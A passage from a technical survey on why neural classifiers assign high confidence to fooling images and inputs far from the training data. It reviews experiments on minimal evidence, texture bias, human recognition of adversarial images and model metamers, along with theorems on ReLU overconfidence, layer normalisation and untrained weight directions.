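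Their results conflict with those of Carter and colleagues in two ways. Inception v3 needed about 24% of the image, compared with 9% in Carter and colleagues' work, even though the requirement was weaker. Misclassified images also needed larger sets than correctly classified ones, while Carter and colleagues had found the opposite on CIFAR-10.

The search methods probably account for some of this. Kelly and colleagues' program masks large blocks and then divides the useful ones. Earlier work with it found that the surviving pixels nearly always overlap the object. Carter and colleagues' ImageNet program ranks individual pixels by their gradients, so it can select a scattered set that no block-based search would try. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) used superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. In photographs of Egyptian cats, the regions that were enough to produce the label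 included eyes and ears.

A network can thus assign the same label to a cat's ear or to a scattering of dots, and which one the researcher finds depends on what the search program is designed to look for. Either is enough to produce the label, but this doesn't show which one the network relied on when it had the whole photograph. The dots are closer to a fooling image, because an optimiser picked them for their effect on one network.

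### Deleting words from a question

The same thing happens with text. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a method they call input reduction. They removed words from a sentence one at a time, starting with those that mattered least to the model's confidence, as long as the answer stayed the same. In one example, a model was asked about a passage on the inventor Nikola Tesla: "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction cut the question to the single word "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

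Across three tasks, the shortened sentences averaged between 1.5 and 2.3 words. With these, people's scores fell from 81% to 32% on questions about a passage and from 76% to 41% on questions about a picture. When crowd workers compared the shortened sentences with ones that had words deleted at random, they preferred each about equally often.

However, the search left the passage or picture intact. One question about a picture shrank from "What color is the flower?" to "flower?", and the model still answered "yellow". That is a sensible guess if questions about flowers usually concern their colour. The model's confidence is harder to defend in another case, where a passage named the practice grounds of two American football teams and the question asked where the Broncos had practised. After the search removed the word "Broncos", nobody could know which ground was meant, but the model's confidence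 stayed at about 0.9.

Feng and colleagues attribute this confidence to training that never taught the models to lower it on such inputs. They then trained the models further to spread their probabilities evenly on shortened sentences. For questions about a passage, the average length to which a question could be cut without changing the model's answer rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. On each of the other two tasks, the average length rose by well under one word.

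### Adding up local evidence

A classifier that adds up small clues can be confident without a whole object. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network, BagNet, that works in exactly this way. It scores each small patch $x_i$ of an image separately for every class $c$ and averages the scores over all $N$ patches to get the logit:

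$$z_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_c(x_i)$$

Here $e_c(x_i)$ is the evidence for class $c$ in patch $i$. The formula does not use the positions of the patches, so the network has no information about how they fit together. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct class was among its top five for 87.6% of ImageNet test images. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, top-five accuracy was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's.

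Brendel and Bethge point out that, in such a network, five unconnected wheels are stronger evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle. The frame and saddle take up patches that could have held more wheels. If patches did not overlap, the highest-scoring image for any class would be its best patch repeated across the canvas. This fits the patterned images that Nguyen and colleagues evolved, such as the one with repeated remote-control buttons, and it explains why removing some of the copies lowered the confidence.

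The clues can be valid for the dataset but odd. BagNet often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold up their catch for the camera.

Ordinary networks resemble BagNet to different degrees. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled images into textures that kept local features but lost overall shapes, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Parts of an image more than about 30 pixels apart also had nearly independent effects on the network's score. Deeper networks showed more interaction between distant parts, so the simple averaging account fits them less well.

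### Texture, parts and whole shapes

A related claim is that networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. It comes mainly from a test by Geirhos and colleagues, who combined the shape of one object with the texture of another and found that networks mostly followed the texture and people the shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object that the texture also covered the background, which gave it more area than the shape, and that people answered by clicking on silhouettes. These objections make the result hard to interpret.

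*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the images do not clearly show either object. When convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, they named the shape for 4% of the images, the texture for 21%, and neither for the rest.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They cut images into squares and shuffled the squares, or smoothed away fine texture while keeping the edges. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that remained.

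| Viewer | 9 pieces shuffled | 36 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training did well when images were cut into nine pieces and shuffled, but badly with 36 pieces, each about 37 pixels wide. It seems to have depended more on medium-sized parts than on texture or the layout of the whole object. Cutting also creates false edges, which may have lowered the scores on their own. Shuffling nine pieces hardly affected people either, so they too can name an object from its parts. The evidence that networks use also varies with the subject. Networks trained on medical images generally depended more on colour, and those trained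 on aerial and satellite images more on texture.

Some newer models do use the overall arrangement. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) generated pairs of pictures. Both pictures in a pair contain the same 16 square pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A model scored a point only if it labelled both pictures correctly, and guessing among the nine categories would succeed about 1% of the time. BagNet scored near chance. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, a transformer of similar size trained on images and captions, scored 77.8%. The two transformers were almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

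Adding up local clues does not seem to be the whole explanation. If it were, models like SigLIP should be hard to fool, but Freiberger and colleagues fooled SigLIP, and Gupta, Pandya and colleagues fooled DINOv3 with nearly blank canvases. DINOv3's predecessor, DINOv2, was among the best models on the anagrams. These studies did not test the same copies of the models, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that a model can be sensitive to whole shapes in real pictures and still give high scores to pictures that have none.

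### What people can identify in fooling images

If a fooling image contains real evidence for its label, people should be able to find some of it. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* through eight experiments, most with about 200 people each. Five used Nguyen and colleagues' images (the others used altered digits, photographs and three-dimensional objects). In most of them, participants learned that a machine had labelled the pictures and had to guess the labels.

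*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) later reanalysed the data. The table shows its averages beside the figures Zhou and Firestone emphasised, the share of participants who agreed with the network more often than chance.

| Task | Chance | Mean agreement | Participants above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned image: network's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
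| Patterned image: network's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| Patterned image: guess the network's label from 48 | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| Patterned image: "What is this?", same 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
| Label: find the matching one of eight static images | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |

The same answers look very different in the two right-hand columns. With 48 images and 48 labels, random guessing would average one match, so a participant with as few as two matches counted as agreeing with the network. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of those with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that, by this rule, about 45% of participants guessing at random would have counted as agreeing. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label tasks matched the network on half of the images or more.

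Ten per cent agreement is still nearly five times chance, and the effect held when people simply said what they saw. Agreement varied between images. A few, such as one labelled "chainlink fence", plainly depict their class, but for 21 of the 48 agreement was at or below chance.

### How the alternatives change the result

Zhou and Firestone anticipated that people might succeed through crude similarities, for example by choosing "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob. They therefore also offered the network's second choice as the alternative, which for that image was "pretzel". Agreement with the network fell but stayed above chance. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the second choice may be a weak alternative, because the network gives its first choice a probability of over 99%. The second choice then has almost no probability and may not look like the image to a person.

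The researchers instead chose the three alternative labels for each image by eye. For example, participants shown a glowing orange curve that the network labelled a volcano could choose "volcano", "lighter", "missile" or "table lamp". Over ten such images, they agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Agreement on the same images was 49.8% when the three alternatives were drawn at random from the 48 labels.

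So the orange curve narrows the choice to things that glow or curve, but does not identify a volcano specifically. The researchers made the test hard by picking rivals that resembled the image, but the network's 1,000 classes already included those rivals, and it still gave "volcano" over 99% confidence.

How often people agree with the network depends as much on the choice of image as on the choice of labels. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved several images per class, and another group of participants picked the ones that looked most and least like the class. When the alternative labels were chosen at random, agreement was well above chance for the best images and below chance for the worst, although the network was equally confident in both. An early version of the work, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019), also reports that people's average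 confidence in their answers was far below the network's 99.6%.

Tests with images of static gave mixed results. Zhou and Firestone used eight from the evolutionary search, and people matched them to the classifier's labels at above-chance rates, possibly because some have a faint object near the centre. Dujmović and colleagues used gradients to make new static images that fooled AlexNet and ResNet-18, then asked people to pick the right image out of three. People agreed with the classifiers only at chance level, and did not do reliably better on any single image. They were also at chance on static evolved to be classified as handwritten digits.

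Finally, the researchers chose 20 images that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike with high confidence. If networks agree because an image has features of the class, one might expect people to agree too. People picked the networks' label more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but less often than chance when the alternatives were similar-looking classes. Agreement between networks is therefore weak evidence that an image resembles its label, at least when the networks learned from the same photographs.

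Zhou and Firestone offer an interpretation that withstands most of this criticism. People distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone mistaking it for one. A classifier with a fixed list of classes cannot express this difference.

### Model metamers

The images so far came from searches for a high score or for a small set of pixels. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, instead started with white noise and adjusted it until the values inside a chosen layer of a network closely matched those for a particular photograph. All later layers then closely matched too, including the class scores. The researchers call the resulting image a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that a person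 cannot tell apart.

The researchers made metamers for ten standard vision networks and asked people to sort them into 16 categories. Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs. Metamers from the last layers often looked like noise, and people sorted them with close to chance accuracy, although the networks gave them the same labels as the photographs. Results were similar for networks trained to recognise spoken words, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

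A late-layer metamer is a synthetic image that produces almost the same values in a network's late layer as a real photograph does. By that layer, the network has discarded the information that would distinguish the two. Metamers therefore rule out the explanation that fooling images succeed by pushing a network's internal values far beyond their normal range.

Reliance on texture does not explain the result either. Feather and colleagues tested networks that rely less on texture because they were trained on images with altered textures, and people found these networks' metamers just as hard to recognise. Training on adversarial examples made metamers easier to recognise, but those from late layers were still harder for people to recognise than photographs.

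Other networks mostly failed to recognise a standard network's late-layer metamers, and the metamers they did recognise tended to be ones that people could recognise too. If the metamers contained a subtle signal that all networks detect and people miss, other networks should have done much better. So most of what makes a late-layer metamer equivalent to a photograph is specific to the network that produced it.

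### Which images contain real evidence

The description "exploits valid but partial evidence" fits best where people or other networks can use the same features. Many patterned images pass this test, as do cat's ears, bamboo and some shortened questions. However, the evidence usually supports a group of classes, and doesn't justify the network's near-certainty about one of them. Its validity also depends on which images the network is classifying. Red stitching is a good sign of a baseball among photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, but not among patterns that a program has evolved to contain it.

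Classifiers respond to nothing meaningful in gradient-made static and most late-layer metamers, if "meaningful" refers to the object named by the label. They do respond to a precise arrangement of pixels in these images. Nearly blank canvases seem to belong in the same group, because they depend on the exact choice of dots and rarely work on another version of CLIP.

Scattered pixel remnants and evolved static fall in between. The training on random pixels indicates that the remnants contain some real evidence, but other networks recover only a little of what the original network responds to. People sometimes find a trace of the object in evolved static and sometimes find nothing. Networks gave 99% confidence both to patterns that resemble their class and to static in which nobody could find anything, so that score does not distinguish any of these cases.

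## Mathematical results on confidence away from the data

A successful search proves that a network gives high confidence to some meaningless images, but it doesn't explain why or show whether other networks must do the same. Researchers have proposed three main explanations. A classifier may assign each class far more of the input space than its examples fill. Its logits may keep growing linearly as inputs move away from the data. Training may also leave the network's response in some directions at its random initial value. All three can be true at once, and the mathematical results behind them hold only under particular conditions.

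### How much room each class gets

Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis attributes high confidence away from the data to how discriminative models divide the input space. AlexNet is a discriminative model, which means it estimates the probability of a label given an image, $p(y \mid x)$, but not the probability of the image itself. Such a model divides the whole input space among its classes, including the parts with no data. The region for "lion" may be much larger than the part that photographs of lions occupy, so an image deep inside that region may get high confidence without being close to any photograph of a lion.

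A generative model also estimates $p(x)$, so a system could trust its labels less when an image is improbable. Nguyen and colleagues thought this might make the system harder to fool, but the generative models of 2014 could not handle ImageNet. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a generative model that classified MNIST digits with an error rate of 0.88%, and small adversarial changes raised the rate to 97.5%. They used altered digits instead of unrecognisable images, so their result does not rule out the suggestion, but it shows that generative training alone is not enough to make a classifier robust.

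In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) directly measured the effective dimension of class regions. A class's region is the set of all inputs to which a network gives that class more than 50% probability. CIFAR-10's input space has 3,072 dimensions, far too many to map by random sampling, so they took random flat slices through a training image of some other class and used gradients to search each slice for a point in the target region. Two flat sets usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the space. In three dimensions, for example, a random line nearly always misses another line but hits a plane. If slices of 30 dimensions were just enough to find the target region reliably, its effective dimension would be about 3,072 − 30 = 3,042.

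For a well-trained ResNet, all ten class regions had effective dimensions above 3,000. But the images of a single class had an effective dimension of about 4.5, and 98 dimensions captured 90% of their variance. A vision transformer also had regions of very high dimension. The regions therefore extend far beyond the data, as hypothesized.

However, a region can have many dimensions and still have no volume. A plane has no volume in three-dimensional space, and a flat set of 3,000 dimensions has none in a space of 3,072. A gradient search could reach such a region from almost anywhere, even though random pixels would never land in it. Fort and colleagues also describe no limit on pixel values in their search, so some of the points it found may not be valid images.

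Good classifiers can also have large high-confidence regions. The regions had higher dimension in networks that were wider, had more training images or were more robust to noise, and lower dimension in networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. Averaging the outputs of several networks was the exception, because it improved accuracy but lowered the dimension. The classes also occupy unequal shares of the input space. In Goodfellow and colleagues' noise test on MNIST, the network labelled 45.3% of its false positives as 5s and none as 8s.

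The hypothesis also does not explain why confidence stays high, or even rises, far from the boundaries. A classifier can assign a large region to one class with low confidence. With ten classes, for example, it could assign every distant point to some class with a confidence of 10.1%.

### Linear regions

Many networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so $\sigma(t) = \max(0, t)$. The graph of a sum of such units is made of straight pieces. For example, $\max(0, x) + 2\max(0, x-3)$ is flat below 0, has a slope of 1 between 0 and 3, and has a slope of 3 after that.

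The same happens in many dimensions. For a given input, each hidden unit is either on or off. While this pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies by and adds fixed numbers, so its logits have the form $f(x) = Vx + a$, where the matrix $V$ has one row per class. Finitely many units have finitely many on-off patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many linear regions. Each region has flat sides and is convex, which means that a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. Convolutions, residual connections and max or average pooling keep the logits piecewise linear.

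More data can improve the fit inside the training range without changing what happens outside it. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes small ReLU networks that learned $x^2$ between −3 and 3. Extra training points cut the error almost tenfold by moving the breaks between linear pieces to better positions, while the number of breaks hardly changed. There was no data beyond 3 to produce another break, so the last piece continues forever. With a slope close to 6, it would reach only about 51 at $x = 10$, where the correct value is 100.

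### Confidence along a ray

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, worked out what this means for confidence. They multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, which moves it away from the origin along a straight ray. Suppose that no linear region has two identical rows in its matrix $V$. Then for almost every $x$ there is a class $k$ whose softmax probability $p_k$ satisfies

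$$p_k(\alpha x) \to 1 \quad \text{as} \quad \alpha \to \infty.$$

The proof first shows that the ray eventually stays in one region. The ray cannot leave a region and come back, because each region is convex and so contains the whole segment between any two of its points. There are only finitely many regions, so the ray can change region only finitely many times.

In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k$, where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. This is linear in $\alpha$, with slope $\langle v_k, x \rangle$. As $\alpha$ increases, the gap between the logit with the largest slope and every other logit grows without limit. Softmax depends only on these gaps, so the probability of the class with the largest slope tends to 1.

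For example, with two classes, the first logit minus the second might be $0.2a - 1$ at distance $a$ along a ray. At $a = 1$ the difference is −0.8, so the second class leads with a confidence of 0.69. At $a = 5$ the classes are level, with a confidence of 0.5. At $a = 50$ the difference is 9, and the first class has a confidence of 0.9999. Confidence can therefore fall before it rises as an input moves away from the data. The constant −1 affects where the lead changes, but only the slope affects the limit.

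The conditions are mild. Two identical rows would mean two logits change in exactly the same way throughout a region, as happens if every unit in some layer is off and the output is constant. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine another way this could happen in a normally trained network. "Almost every" excludes the rare directions in which two classes tie for the steepest slope.

The proof does not depend on how the network was trained, so the result holds for a network with random weights and for one with perfect accuracy. Temperature scaling does not prevent this high confidence. Dividing the logits in the example by 10 only moves the point of 0.9999 confidence from $a = 50$ to $a = 455$. Hein and colleagues conclude that the problem is inherent in the architecture. But the theorem does not specify the distance at which confidence becomes high, and for a particular network that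 distance could be enormous.

### Classifiers that become unsure far away

Hein and colleagues proved the opposite result for radial basis function networks, the type that made no errors in Goodfellow and colleagues' noise test. For each class $k$, such a network adds up bumps centred on the training points $t_1, \dots, t_N$, with a weight $c_{ki}$ for each bump:

$$f_k(x) = \sum_{i} c_{ki} \exp\left(-\gamma \, \|x - t_i\|^2\right)$$

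Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training point, and let $A$ be the largest value of $\sum_i |c_{ji} - c_{ki}|$ over all pairs of classes $j$ and $k$. Every bump has shrunk to at most $e^{-\gamma r^2}$ at $x$, so no two logits can differ by more than $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$. It follows that all $K$ probabilities are within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once

$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}\right).$$

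With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$, a distance of 2.64 is enough to put every probability between 9% and 11%. This network also divides the whole space among its classes, since one class nearly always has a slightly higher probability than the others. Large class regions alone therefore do not produce high confidence. However, the guarantee has the usual weakness of pixel distance, and the network generalises poorly.

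Averaging predictions over many settings of the weights also changes the limit. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) replaced the single trained setting with a Gaussian distribution around it. Far out on a ray, each sampled network assigns nearly full confidence to one class, but different samples can predict different classes. Suppose the slope of the logit difference has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. About 2.3% of the samples then have a negative slope and predict the other class, so the averaged confidence levels off near 97.7%, which is still too high for inputs far from the data. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) also notes that, with two classes, confidence tends to a constant below 1 that need not be close to 50%.

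### Scaling noise, and the limits of a picture

Hein and colleagues also measured how much an input must be scaled up before a network becomes highly confident. For each image of uniform random noise, they looked for the smallest multiplier, at least 1, that gave 99.9% confidence. The scaled images usually had pixel values outside the valid range, so the researchers clipped them back to it and counted how many still had over 95% confidence. The table gives the results for ordinarily trained networks, each tested on 10,000 noise images.

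| Training data | Median factor | Over 95% confidence after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

These distances are modest compared with what the theorem allows. For one MNIST network, which Hein and colleagues had trained to give low confidence on noise, the median scaling factor was $3 \times 10^{15}$.

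The theorem does not directly cover real images, because their pixel values have a maximum and a limit as $\alpha$ goes to infinity cannot determine how a classifier behaves within that bound. A noise image from CIFAR-10's input space already has some values close to the maximum, so scaling it up even slightly pushes them out of the valid range. At a factor of 8.1, the scaled image's vector is nearly five times as long as that of an entirely white image.

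Clipping does not close this gap. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values end up at the maximum, so the clipped image is mostly white with scattered darker and coloured dots. It no longer lies on the ray and may be in a different linear region. The theorem therefore does not explain the last column of the table, which is an experimental finding. The researchers had also adjusted the brightness of these images until the network was confident, so the column does not give a rate for ordinary noise.

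Linear behaviour can still matter inside the box because small changes add up across many dimensions, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued. Suppose the difference between two logits is a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, with each weight 0.01 in size. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its weight moves the difference by 3.07, enough to raise confidence from 50% to about 96%. If the directions are chosen at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the difference typically moves by only 0.06. This is consistent with the network that made no errors on plain noise but failed after a single gradient step. When Goodfellow and colleagues increased the size of such a step on one MNIST digit, the logits moved towards extreme values along nearly straight pieces.

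Two findings count against steady growth as a complete explanation. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) cites experiments by Kang and colleagues in which networks with very high-dimensional inputs drifted towards a constant answer on unfamiliar data. That answer was the constant with the lowest training error, which for a classifier with equally common classes would mean equal probabilities. This drift can happen at moderate distances without contradicting a theorem about the limit. The second finding is that Feather and colleagues' metamers had ordinary logits.

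### Why normalisation changes the argument

The theorem does not apply to vision transformers such as ViT-B/16, because their attention layers and smooth activation functions do not give piecewise linear logits. They also normally apply layer normalisation just before the output layer. This step subtracts the mean of a vector's $n$ entries and divides by their standard deviation. Whatever the input, the resulting vector $\tilde z$ has length $\sqrt{n}$ (or zero, if all the entries are equal). If $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the output weights and bias of class $k$, then

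$$f_k - f_j = (w_k - w_j) \cdot \tilde z + b_k - b_j \le \|w_k - w_j\| \sqrt{n} + |b_k - b_j|.$$

Networks usually also rescale and shift the entries of $\tilde z$ by learned amounts, which changes the size of this bound but does not remove it. Because the logit gaps are bounded, their growth alone cannot make confidence approach 1.

The bound does not prevent very high confidence in practice. A gap of about 10 is enough for that, and gaps of this size are common even on real photographs. With $n = 768$, equal biases and a weight difference of length 1, the gap can reach 27.7, which gives the other class a probability of about one in a trillion. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, ViT-B/16 was also the easiest of the three networks to fool with static.

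Ziomek and colleagues proved a broader result for infinitely wide, fully connected networks that predict a number instead of a class. A single layer-normalisation layer anywhere in such a network keeps the predicted value, averaged over random starting weights, bounded for every training set. Without one, some training sets make that average grow without limit as inputs move away from the data. In small experiments, predictions from networks without the layer continued the trend at the edge of the data, while predictions from networks with it levelled off.

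Levelling off sometimes improved accuracy as well. When Ziomek and colleagues trained networks on small proteins and tested them on larger ones, the normalised networks explained about 50% of the variance, against 31% for the standard network. But they do not claim that stable outputs are correct, and a classifier's logits could also level off with a large gap between them, which would keep its confidence high.

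### Directions that training never changes

High confidence far from the data can also come from the random initial weights. For example, suppose a classifier with two inputs and two classes has the logit difference $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and its training set has one example of the first class at $(1, 0)$ and one of the second at $(-1, 0)$. Each training step changes $w_2$ in proportion to the examples' values of $x_2$, which are both zero, so $w_2$ keeps its initial value. If that value is 0.5, the input $(0, 20)$ has a logit difference of 10 and a confidence of 0.99995, although nothing in the data links $x_2$ to either class.

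Two ordinary training choices, a smaller initial weight and weight decay, lower this confidence. If $w_2$ starts at 0.05, the confidence is 0.73. Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, whether or not the data affect it. If each step removes 0.1% of the weight, a starting value of 0.5 falls to about 0.003 after 5,000 steps, and the confidence drops to 0.52.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that ReLU networks can have the same weakness. Their network has $d$ inputs and $m$ hidden units. The data lie exactly on a flat subspace, which leaves $\ell$ dimensions unused. Training changes only the first layer, whose weights start with a variance of $1/d$. Let $x_0$ be any point on the subspace and $k$ the number of hidden units that are on for it. With probability at least $1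 - e^{-\ell/16}$, the part of the output's gradient that points into the unused dimensions has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

If half the units are on and 90% of the dimensions are unused, the output changes at a rate of at least 0.47 per unit of distance in some unused direction. For comparison, an input with 10,000 values of about 1 each has a length of about 100.

A second theorem shows that the label changes near $x_0$, which a large gradient at one point does not guarantee. It gives a change in the unused dimensions that flips the label. If a fixed share of the units is on and a fixed share of the dimensions is unused, the size of this change is at most a constant times the output at $x_0$. The same direction flips the label for every input on the subspace, but it must be reversed for inputs of the other class.

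This second theorem needs a strong assumption, $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2 d)$. For MNIST images, which have 784 inputs, this limits the network to three hidden units. Melamed and colleagues call the condition a limitation of their proof technique, and the gradient bound does not need it. Real images also do not lie exactly on a flat subspace. In MNIST, 153 directions account for 95% of the variance, but the remaining 5% lies in the other directions, so training can still change the weights along them.

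Their experiments suggest that the effect also occurs outside these assumptions. They trained three-layer networks on MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions, and divided the first layer's starting weights by various factors. With smaller starting weights, flipping a label took a larger change in the unused dimensions, while the change needed within the 32 dimensions stayed almost the same. They also proved that weight decay acts like smaller starting weights, because after $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$, the untrained part of each weight has been multiplied by $(1 - \eta\lambda)^T$.

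### From nearby flips to distant confidence

Melamed and colleagues' theorems are about small changes close to the data, but their set-up also determines what happens far away. Start at a data point $x_0$ and move a distance $a$ in an unused direction $z$. Hidden unit $i$ receives $\langle w_i, x_0 \rangle + a \langle \hat w_i, z \rangle$, where $\hat w_i$ is the part of its weights that training never changed. At large distances the second term dominates, so the output grows at a rate of

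$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0, \langle \hat w_i, z \rangle),$$

where $u_i$ is the unit's fixed output weight. Without weight decay, every number in this sum comes from the random start or the chosen direction. The network becomes nearly certain, and the starting weights alone decide which class it is certain of.

If this mechanism caused most fooling images, networks with different random starting weights would often disagree about them. Consistent with this, the noise that Borji's search produced for one ImageNet network rarely fooled another. But a second AlexNet with different starting weights gave most evolved patterned images the same label as the first, so those patterns must depend largely on features learned in training.

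Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that the weakness disappears if training runs long enough. They rely on an earlier theorem that when both layers are trained with logistic loss, the weights keep growing and their direction converges to a combination of the training examples. The untrained part of the weights then becomes negligible relative to the trained part.

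The two-input classifier shows that this objection applies much more to nearby adversarial examples than to confidence far from the data. Training keeps increasing $w_1$ while $w_2$ stays at 0.5. If the point $(1, 0)$ moves along the second input, it reaches the decision boundary at $(1, -10)$ when $w_1$ is 5 and at $(1, -20)$ when $w_1$ is 10. Small changes that flip a label therefore vanish, as Haldar and colleagues argue. But the input $(0, 20)$ still gets a confidence of 0.99995 however large $w_1$ becomes, because confidence depends on the actual size of the logits.

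Haldar and colleagues offer a different explanation for nearby flips, one that still applies after long training. In their model, the data form clusters, and each cluster has a random offset in the unused dimensions. Training puts weight on these offsets, and on normal data those weights act as extra constants. An attacker can exploit them by changing values that normally never vary. They proved that as the number of unused dimensions grows, the change needed per input value shrinks towards zero, while the total length of the change levels off. The proof assumes a two-layer network, training to convergence and clusters whose centres lie in nearly perpendicular directions.

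They tested this by adding a grey border to MNIST digits. A border three pixels wide raises the number of inputs from 784 to 1,156 without adding any information, and networks trained on images with wider borders were easier to fool. They also trained networks to tell dogs from churches at three resolutions. The estimated dimension of the data hardly changed between 64 and 320 pixels a side, but the networks became more vulnerable to the same change per pixel. This is partly because the larger image has 25 times as many pixels, so the small changes add up to a larger total.

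### Weight decay and curved data

In the flat-subspace theory, enough weight decay removes the leftover weights, but the usual amount does not prevent high confidence in practice. All the networks in Hein and colleagues' scaling test had weight decay, and in Haldar and colleagues' simulations it improved robustness only slightly. It may also make some networks more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports experiments on vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 with increasing weight decay. Weight decay can confine a network's features to fewer dimensions, where they overlap more, and the results suggest that this overlap can make attacks easier. This weakness is distinct from leftover weights, so the same weight decay setting could reduce those weights while increasing the overlap.

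The set of real photographs is probably curved, and Melamed and colleagues left open whether their theorems extend to curved data. A simple example shows that, in principle, curved data don't determine a classifier's outputs away from the data. Suppose all the data lie on the circle $x^2 + y^2 = 1$. The function $c(x^2 + y^2 - 1)$ is zero everywhere on the circle, so adding it to a logit changes no prediction there. Moving outward from the circle, the function initially changes at a rate of $2c$, and $c$ can be any number.

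Anders and colleagues proved a general version in 2020, which *How to track your tangent space* (2026) restates. For any smooth manifold with fewer dimensions than the space around it, there is a function that is zero on the manifold but has any chosen gradients pointing off it, subject to a technical condition. Two models can therefore agree on every real input and differ completely just off the manifold. The theorem proves only that such functions exist, not that training produces them. *How to track your tangent space* argues that a network's capacity, optimiser and regularisation all limit which functions training can produce, and reports experiments in which the gradients pointing off the manifold in trained networks were highly informative.

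## Measurements of how trained networks respond to unfamiliar inputs

Trained classifiers are usually less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, which seems to contradict the ReLU theorem and the successful searches. Hein and colleagues took the four ordinarily trained networks from their scaling test and measured their average confidence on images with valid pixel values. In the table, "noise accepted" is the share of noise images that pass a confidence threshold set to accept 95% of the network's own test images.

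| Training data | Own test images | Other image collections | Noise | Noise accepted | Optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.492 to 0.821 | 0.463 | 0.0% | 1.000 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.980 | 0.722 to 0.732 | 0.720 | 32.5% | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.738 to 0.800 | 0.825 | 81.8% | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.531 to 0.592 | 0.614 | 92.8% | 1.000 |

Half of the noise images were training images with shuffled pixels, and the other half had pixel values drawn uniformly at random. Hein and colleagues then smoothed all of them and stretched the contrast, which produced broad blotches instead of the fine grain of television static.

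Average confidence fell on every unfamiliar collection but stayed far above the minimum of 0.1 for ten classes. A threshold on the MNIST network's confidence would have rejected almost all of the noise, but one on the CIFAR-10 network's confidence would have let most of it through. The CIFAR-10 network was also more confident on noise than on photographs of classrooms (0.738), so confidence did not always fall as images looked stranger.

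The type of noise matters too. Goodfellow and colleagues' MNIST network was wrongly confident on 98% of noise samples, but those samples had impossible pixel values and no smoothing. The two networks also differed, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the noise from that of the network.

### An average and a maximum

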